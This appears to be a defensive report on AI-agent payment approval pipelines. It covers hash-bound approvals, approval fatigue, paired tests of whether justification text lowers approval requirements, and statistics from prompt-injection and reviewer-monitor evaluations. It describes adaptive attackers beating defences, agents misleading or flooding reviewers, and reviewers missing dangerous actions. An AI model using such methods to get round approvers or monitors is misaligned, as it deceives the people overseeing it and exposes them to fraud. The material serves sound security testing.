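1. Code writes the payment in a fixed format, with the payee's identifier, the amount, the currency, the account number and the payment reference, and stores this record.
2. It computes a fingerprint of the record with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string. A change to a single digit gives a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same one.
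3. The screen displays the stored record.
4. Each approval contains the fingerprint, the approver's identity and an expiry time.
5. Immediately before the payment, code computes the fingerprint again.

If x is the payment on the screen, x′ is the payment about to run and H is the hash function, the payment runs only if

H(x′) = H(x)

and two valid, unused approvals contain that fingerprint. If the agent changes the amount to 4,801 euros after one person has approved, both approvers have to start again. The software also marks the approvals as used, so that the agent cannot make the same payment twice. OWASP likewise recommends a final check at execution, a time limit, and a separate authorisation for each transaction.

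The record has to contain the account number itself. If it contained only "the account on file", somebody could edit the supplier record after approval and redirect the money without changing the fingerprint. Files have the same problem, because the path an approver saw can later lead to a different file. ASU therefore resolves the path to its final location before it computes the fingerprint.

ASU leaves the agent's explanation out of the fingerprint, so rewording the explanation neither creates a new request nor voids an approval. The log should still keep the explanation as the approvers saw it, because an auditor may want to know what persuaded them.

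European payment law has a similar requirement for online payments. According to the *Transaction Confirmation White Paper* (2020) from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, the payer must see the amount and the payee during every phase of the payment, and the authorisation must be specific to that amount and payee. Kodathala and colleagues write that, under the law's technical standards, changing either one invalidates the authorisation code. A one-time code that isn't tied to a payment would confirm only that the customer is present, so a thief who obtained it could use it for a different payment.

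Many agent systems still accept approvals that don't name a specific action. Kodathala and colleagues found that the action could change between approval and execution in four of the eight packages where they could measure this. In their simulations, attacks that altered or reused an approval always succeeded when the approval named no specific action, but none succeeded against ASU.

Showing the approver only the amount and payee is nearly sufficient for a bank transfer, but other actions have more details that matter. In a simulation in which the approver saw only those two fields, 20% of attacks succeeded, compared with 6% when the approver saw the full card. Many of these attacks used emails in which the harm was in the text or an extra recipient. The percentages depend on assumptions about what a person overlooks.

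Banks often have customers compare transaction details on a second device. Kiljan, Vranken and van Eekelen (2016), in *User-friendly Manual Transfer of Authenticated Online Banking Transaction Data*, object that this makes people process the same information twice and turns them into an unnecessary point of failure. They studied an alternative, "what you enter is what you sign", in which the user enters the critical information. The same idea could be used on the invoice screen. The approver couldn't complete the check by glancing at the screen and pressing a button, because she would have to phone the supplier on the old number and type in the account number she hears, which code would then compare with the payment.

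### Approval fatigue

A fingerprint guarantees that the approved payment is the one that runs, but not that anybody thought about the decision. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, warned that phone users who often see requests in harmless situations may get used to them and approve everything. Anthropic calls the same problem in coding agents approval fatigue. Some users stop reading the prompts, and others turn them off. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, and Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

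Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most prompts concern routine commands and approving them could be correct. Anthropic contrasts this figure with users' responses to the plans that the agent presents for approval, 39% of which they reject. But a user may reject a plan just because she prefers another way of doing the work, so the gap between the two rates doesn't measure attention to danger.

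Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more direct. A research vendor had them work on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded the tester's answer.

The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't report whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was random. If it wasn't, some of the decline could come from hurried testers, who reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

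| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The 116 commands in the right-hand column are the 11% that, as Willison points out, auto mode would have let through. The testers caught only six of them. If someone as inattentive as the testers had checked everything auto mode allowed, the total caught would have risen from 937 to 943. A person in that role might do better than the testers, because auto mode would remove most of the prompts that tire people out.

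These results have limited bearing on the invoice. The testers had no code or money of their own at stake, and a classifier can catch a clearly dangerous command more easily than a payment that looks routine. Anthropic makes the product that performed best. The experiment also did not vary the explanation given with the command, so it did not test the effect of a justification. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

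People can do better in other conditions. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, even participants who saw only a short description refused 45% of the violating requests. They knew their task was to review requests, and half of the requests were bad, so they had reason to stay alert. An approver who sees one fraudulent invoice a year is in a situation closer to that of Anthropic's testers.

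The company should therefore use its approvers' attention sparingly. Thirty payments a day is manageable if code has already settled the routine ones, and the software can limit how many requests wait for one person at a time. Even with such limits, an agent that flooded an imperfect approver with requests succeeded 45% to 60% of the time in simulations by Kodathala and colleagues. The software should also not treat a long run of approvals as a reason to stop asking, because the run may come from fatigue and deadline pressure, as *Let the Agent Do It?* notes.

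### Show the justification, hide it or delay it?

Explanations seem to make phone users more likely to grant permission requests. Cao (2020) recorded how 1,780 Android users in ten countries responded to permission requests over 30 days. Users denied explained requests about half as often as unexplained ones. The apps' developers decided which requests to explain, so the explanations may not account for the whole difference.

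In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI system. The researchers varied whether the system's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| What came with the answer | Participants agreed when it was right | Participants agreed when it was wrong |
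|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In a study of 308 participants, explanations made people agree with an answer more often, whether or not it was right. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, but 189 participants never opened any. The invoice screen should display the facts themselves, because many approvers won't follow a link.

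The effect of an explanation also depends on the task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found no significant benefit from explanations in visual puzzles. On questions from a law-school admission test, explanations by a language model raised accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5% and the share of the AI's errors that participants corrected from 27.5% to 47.5%. This may be because the questions contained everything needed to check the argument. An approver can't check the finance director's supposed agreement in this way.

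These results support hiding the justification when the facts are sufficient, as they are for the invoice. The strongest reason to show it is that the approver can sometimes spot a false statement in it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants agreed with 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, but with only 69.7% when it contradicted itself. An approver who reads "the finance director has already agreed" on the same screen as "Approvals so far: none" may notice the conflict and call the director, but a more careful fraudster would not mention the director, so there would be no conflict to notice.

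If the interface hides the text completely, an approver who wants to know why a payment is urgent will ask the clerk, probably by chat, where his answer will appear without a label or any facts beside it.

A compromise is to have the approver choose approve, refuse or hold from the facts alone, and to show her the justification only after the software has recorded this initial choice. Researchers call this kind of intervention cognitive forcing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) lists it among the methods that encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves.

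The evidence for this order is only indirect. In another of their experiments, Cohen and colleagues had 27 people solve puzzles in three stages: alone, then with the AI's answer, then with its explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, with the explanation. Confidence rose only at the last stage, so a late explanation can still make people surer without making them more accurate. The experiment had no group that saw the explanation first, so it doesn't show whether the delay helped.

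A first judgement can also make people stubborn. Participants who were more confident in their own answer were less likely to switch when the AI disagreed. This protects an approver who has already decided to refuse, but an approver who has confidently approved may overlook a warning sign in the text.

For payments, delaying the justification seems worth the extra click if the company adds the escalate-only rule. Under that rule, an approver who has read the justification can change an approval to a hold or a refusal at once. To change a hold or a refusal to an approval, the approver needs something the requester didn't write, such as the result of the phone call to the supplier. When a customer asks for a refund for a cracked cup, the complaint is the only evidence, so the customer's words have to be on the screen from the start, under the customer's name and marked as unverified.

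## How can one test whether text changes the outcome?

Hiding the justification from the reviewer model, or showing it to the approvers late, should keep it from weakening a decision. A company can test this by submitting the same 4,800-euro payment several times with different text. If the payment ever requires fewer than two approvers, either the text lowered the requirement or the pipeline is inconsistent.

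### The paired test

In a paired test, the action and the verified context stay fixed and only the text changes, so each payment serves as its own comparison. Five versions of the text cover the main ways it could matter:

- No text.
- A neutral note with no bearing on the decision, for example about the file format of the invoice.
- A favourable description of the payment as routine and the supplier as reliable.
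- A false claim, such as the finance director's agreement.
- An embedded instruction addressed to a language model.

The neutral note shows whether the model reacts to extra words regardless of what they say. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) uses this kind of control to test whether a missing fact mattered to a model's choice. It adds a sentence with that fact to a candidate's profile in one run and an unrelated sentence of about the same length in another. The company should match lengths too, because a long false claim might change the outcome only by crowding out other evidence.

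To keep the context fixed, the test system needs to freeze the supplier records, approvals, model version, instructions and date, since "three days ago" means something different each day. It should run the whole pipeline, from the request form to the final requirement, because text can also do damage when software splits or shortens it. It must have no connection to the bank.

The reviewer fails the test only if the text lowers the approval requirement. Strict non-interference would also forbid the text from raising it, but the escalate-only rule allows that. A reviewer that demands two approvers for every payment would pass this test, so the company also needs to test harmless payments and count how many the reviewer delays.

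*Would this change your answer?* (2026) collected explanations of models' behaviour and found them often compelling but probably wrong in part, so it judged claims about causes by editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour changed. Asking the model whether the text influenced it is no substitute for this kind of test.

### An invented result for the invoice

Suppose the company takes 50 past payments that need two approvers under its rules, and lets a reviewer model set the approval requirement for each. The last two columns compare each version with the first run of the neutral note.

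| Text sent with the payment | Payments given fewer than two approvers | Requirement fell | Requirement rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral note | 2 | | |
| Neutral note, second run | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Favourable description | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| False claim of agreement | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Embedded instruction | 5 | 5 | 2 |

With a coded rule, every number in this table should be zero. Even one fall among the 50 payments would be a bug, and it would be easy to reproduce. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), for example, computes its risk score entirely in code, so the same request and the same records always give the same score. Zeros throughout would not prove that the rule ignores all text, so a programmer would still have to check which fields the code reads.

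When a model makes the decisions, the test result is a rate. Two decisions changed when the neutral note was run again with the same input, so a single fall means little. Decisions vary like this even at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next token. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) had three models judge 150 cases five times each at that setting and reports how often the runs agreed.

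The false claim changed 11 decisions, ten of them downwards. If it had no effect, falls and rises would be equally likely, and the chance of a split at least this uneven would be

2 × (1 + 11) / 2¹¹ ≈ 1.2%

This calculation is the exact McNemar test. The company compared four kinds of text with the neutral note, so it had four chances of a false alarm. Multiplying the p-value by four to account for this gives 4.7%, which is still fairly strong evidence that the claim matters. The requirement fell for 10 of 50 payments, or 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 33%.

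The result for the embedded instruction is less clear. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as five to two about 45% of the time. But with five falls in 50 runs, the confidence interval for the rate of falls is 4% to 21%, so the model may still be quite vulnerable.

More payments would narrow these intervals, while more runs of the same 50 would help less. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing model evaluations, cites work in which the margin of error more than tripled once the calculation accounted for repeated runs of the same item. The analysis also needs to account for failed runs. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 produced no usable plan in 229 of 3,240 runs, and in one benchmark the failure rate differed between versions of the test. The paper therefore reports the results three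 ways, with failed runs dropped, counted as successful attacks, or counted as unsuccessful ones.

Repeated runs are still useful for estimating what happens when someone submits a payment several times. *DUMA-Bench* (2026) uses a measure of whether a system succeeds in every one of k runs. If the invoice keeps its two approvers in nine of ten runs, the estimated chance that it does so three times in a row is

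C(9,3) / C(10,3) = 84 / 120 = 70%

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n.

Such tests can be cheap. Kodathala and colleagues' experiment comparing agents' descriptions with trusted cards cost $8.48 for 6,120 decisions by 15 models. Repeated runs gave the same result on at least 91% of the items.

They also removed the agent's explanation from the card and left the facts in place. This changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model, and none of the differences was statistically significant. So the explanation seems to have had little effect on these models' decisions when the facts were present, which makes hiding it less urgent than the older experiments suggest. But the explanations came from a fixed set that nobody had revised to persuade these models, and 34 decisions per model are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

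### The Trajectory Labs comparison

Public tests of Claude Code and Codex have mostly measured whether attacks succeed, without changing only the text and keeping everything else the same. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran the most direct comparison. It ran each of 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios ten times and had withheld the scenarios from Anthropic. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

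| Agent's model | Approval mode | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% for each model |
| Anthropic's latest models | Permission prompts skipped | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex Full Access | 19.03% |

The second row makes the first less informative about auto mode. If the second row covers the same three models, 0.09% is two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing left to block. Far more attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, 137 of 720 with full access and 42 with Auto-review. The sandbox may account for part of this reduction of more than two thirds.

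The two products also differ in their main models, rules, sandboxes and filters, so the comparison can't show whether a reviewer should see the agent's explanation. Trajectory Labs connected both products to its own browser tools, without the safeguards in either company's browser extension. Anthropic says the results measure the underlying model more than a complete set of safeguards.

Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models in the results. It is unclear which side this favoured. Attacks tuned on one Claude model might work better on its relatives, or they might exploit a weakness that Anthropic has since fixed.

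The test used both products as they were in mid-July 2026. When Anthropic published the results in August, it noted that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before, so the 5.83% may no longer describe Codex.

### What zero in 720 can show

Medicine has a standard way to interpret a count of zero, because small trials often find no cases of a feared side effect. If an attack succeeds with probability π and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − π)ⁿ. The upper limit for π is the value at which this chance is only 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the solution:

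upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 720 attempts, the limit is 0.42%. The "rule of three" in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives nearly the same answer with simpler arithmetic, since 3/720 is about 0.42%.

However, the ten runs of each scenario are not independent. They use the same task and the same injected text, so an attack that fails once will probably fail again. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) ran the same 60 cases three times, and in 27 of 30 categories the number of successful attacks varied by at most one. If all ten runs of a scenario always had the same outcome, the test would contain only 72 independent observations, and the upper limit would be 4.1%.

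The truth is probably somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, 720 runs are worth roughly

720 / (1 + 9ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, that comes to about 131 runs and an upper limit of 2.3%. Nobody can estimate ρ from results that are all zero. The 42 successes against Codex would give some idea of it, but Anthropic doesn't report how they were distributed. They could come from as few as five scenarios or as many as 42.

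If a company received 1,000 invoices a year containing attacks like these, the 0.4% limit would allow about four successes and the 4% limit about 40. Both limits also depend on future attacks resembling the 72 scenarios, which is a stronger assumption than independence.

### Tests of the reviewers alone

Other published figures describe how often a reviewer misses a dangerous action once the agent has proposed it.

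| Reviewer | Test | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Auto mode | Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, before changes | 12% |
| Auto mode | Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, after changes | 7% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic injections that try to run hostile code, leak secrets or upload data | 0.7% |
| Auto-review | All categories of synthetic injection, including deletion and data tampering | 9.8% |

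Anthropic generated the 1,000 attempts itself, many of which were disguised. With that many cases, the confidence interval around 5.7% runs from about 4.4% to 7.3%, so chance is a minor concern compared with how well the generated attempts match real thefts.

Apollo's exercise followed a cycle of finding attacks, fixing the classifier and testing it again. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes three kinds of test: failures inserted into real coding sessions, fixed sets of monitoring problems, and a more dynamic form of red-teaming (attacking a system with its owner's permission). Apollo's account gives no miss rates, and the fall from 12% to 7% is Anthropic's figure. Both rates combine attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic and ones it had held back.

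The improved classifier also missed a few attacks that the old version had caught, so a company should repeat the whole test after every change to a reviewer. Rerunning only the cases that failed before would not reveal these new misses.

Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review detected 99.3% of cases in three categories and 90.2% across all categories, so its detection rate for the remaining cases, deletions and tampering, must have been below 90.2%. If these made up half of all cases, the rate would have been about 81%. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer allowed the missed actions mostly because it rated them as not serious enough, and researchers often agreed. Some of the 9.8% it missed may therefore reflect disagreement over what counts as dangerous.

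These results don't establish whether Auto-review or auto mode is better. Auto-review missed 0.7% and auto mode missed 5.7%, while Trajectory Labs' results appear to favor auto mode, but each company chose its own attacks, which may differ greatly in difficulty. The rates also have different denominators. In Trajectory Labs' test, an attack had to take over the agent before any reviewer mattered, while the tests in the table above start with a dangerous action already proposed.

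Such rates are hard to compare, even when both come from Codex. Attacks succeeded against the whole system 5.83% of the time, while the reviewer's miss rate was 0.7%. If the attacks had been equally hard, the first rate should have been no higher than the second, because many attacks would have failed before they reached the reviewer. The attacks probably differed in difficulty, and some harmful browser actions may never have reached the reviewer.

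Results also depend on what is counted. In another test of Auto-review, using a set of problems called MonitoringBench, OpenAI counted an attack as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any of the agent's actions along the way. The reviewer caught 96.1% on this measure, but it had several chances at each attack. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found similar differences among AI developers' evaluation results of zero or near zero. One result covered repeated runs of a single task, while others counted tasks with up to 30 attempts each. The paper also notes that a 0% reported without a denominator may have been rounded. *PACE* (2026) does not combine attack success rates even across public benchmarks, because each benchmark defines success differently.

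### Attackers who adapt

All of these rates describe a particular collection of attacks. A fraudster who fails can change the text and try again.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop users from obtaining forbidden content. Adaptive attacks, in which an automated attacker revised its text after each attempt, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against source marking, the success rate was as low as 1% with a benchmark's fixed attacks and above 95% with adaptive ones. Against Meta's SecAlign, it rose from 2% to 96%.

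One of the 12, MELON, applies a kind of paired test while the agent works. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, outside text probably caused it. The idea is sound, but an adaptive attacker succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it.

The models in that study are old, and newer ones resist attacks much better. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report that less than 1% of the attacks from the public competition described earlier succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then had 16 agents search for new attacks together. The agents saw how the target responded to each attempt, shared notes and built on each other's best results. The table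 shows the share of 100 scenarios in which the agents found a working attack.

| Target model | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 tries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 tries | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, up to 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |

A test of Gemini 4 Argon with the weaker attacker would have produced no successes in 100 scenarios, just as the Trajectory Labs test produced none in 72. A stronger attacker and a larger budget raised the success rate to 34% against the unchanged target.

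Attackers also did better when they could reuse methods that had worked on earlier targets. The stronger attacker broke 95% of the scenarios with Gemini 3.8 Flash in 150 tries when it could add each successful method to a shared collection, compared with 66% with a fixed collection. The weaker attacker's success rate against the same model rose from 27% to 39% when it could read the target's hidden reasoning. This second result suggests being cautious about how much of a reviewer's reasoning a pipeline returns to the requester after a denial.

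These rates are not estimates for a deployed approval pipeline, because Google switched off the defences outside the model and there was no reviewer. The attacker's goal was also a harmless tool call unrelated to the task, which a model may be less inclined to refuse than a theft. A supplier who attacks the invoice agent would get far less feedback than the attacker in these tests, perhaps only whether the money arrives. A dishonest clerk would get more than the supplier, because he sees the approval requirement each time.

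Deployed reviewers have also failed under this kind of pressure. An outside researcher reported getting past auto mode in August 2026, and OpenAI's red-teamers misled Codex's reviewer into approving commands.

The company can make its paired test adaptive by letting a tester, or a second model, see each result and revise the justification, up to 50 times per payment. It then reports the share of payments for which any version lowered the requirement, along with the number of tries. This share will usually grow with more tries for a reviewer model, but it stays at zero for a coded rule that doesn't read the justification.

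### What to log

No test covers every text that will arrive in real use, so the company also needs a way to find past approvals that depended on wording. OpenAI monitors how often Auto-review approves and rejects requests, how often users overrule it and which commands it flags most. These figures can reveal a sudden change, but not whether a particular sentence caused a particular payment to be approved.

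*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) proposes a structured record for each decision, with the action, a snapshot of the relevant context, the policy, the risk assessment and the limits on what may run. An explanation in ordinary language doesn't count as such a record. To trace the influence of text, the log has to contain the text as well. For each payment, the company should keep:

- the payee, amount, account number and other typed fields
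- the verified facts as they stood at the time, including the date of the last bank change
- every piece of free text exactly as it arrived, with its author and source
- the exact input that the reviewer model received, after any shortening, or the screen that the approver saw
- the versions of the rules, the reviewer model and its instructions
- the decision, the rule or score behind it, and the approvers' logins
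- any choice an approver made before reading the justification

With this record, the company can run the paired test on real decisions. Each week, it removes the free text from the payments that a model approved and resubmits them to a test copy. If the requirement rises in most of several runs, the original approval probably depended on the text, and a person should review it. The company should test promptly, because the model's supplier may retire the version that made the decision.

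Some cases can be found without a rerun. If the pipeline held a payment and later approved one with the same payee, amount and account, the company can check whether anything other than the wording changed. It should search by those three fields rather than by the fingerprint of the whole payment, because the fingerprint also covers the payment reference, which the agent can reword. The company should do the same check when an approver first chose to hold a payment and then approved it after reading the justification.

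The agent must not be able to edit the log. In *Before the Tool Call* (2026), the software that authorises a tool call also returns a signed record of its decision, and any later change to the record would invalidate the signature. Kodathala and colleagues found that none of the ten packages they examined produced an approval record that an outsider could verify.

Records of real use can't replace the paired test. Anthropic had a model regrade Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A paired test avoids this problem by using the same payment with and without the text.
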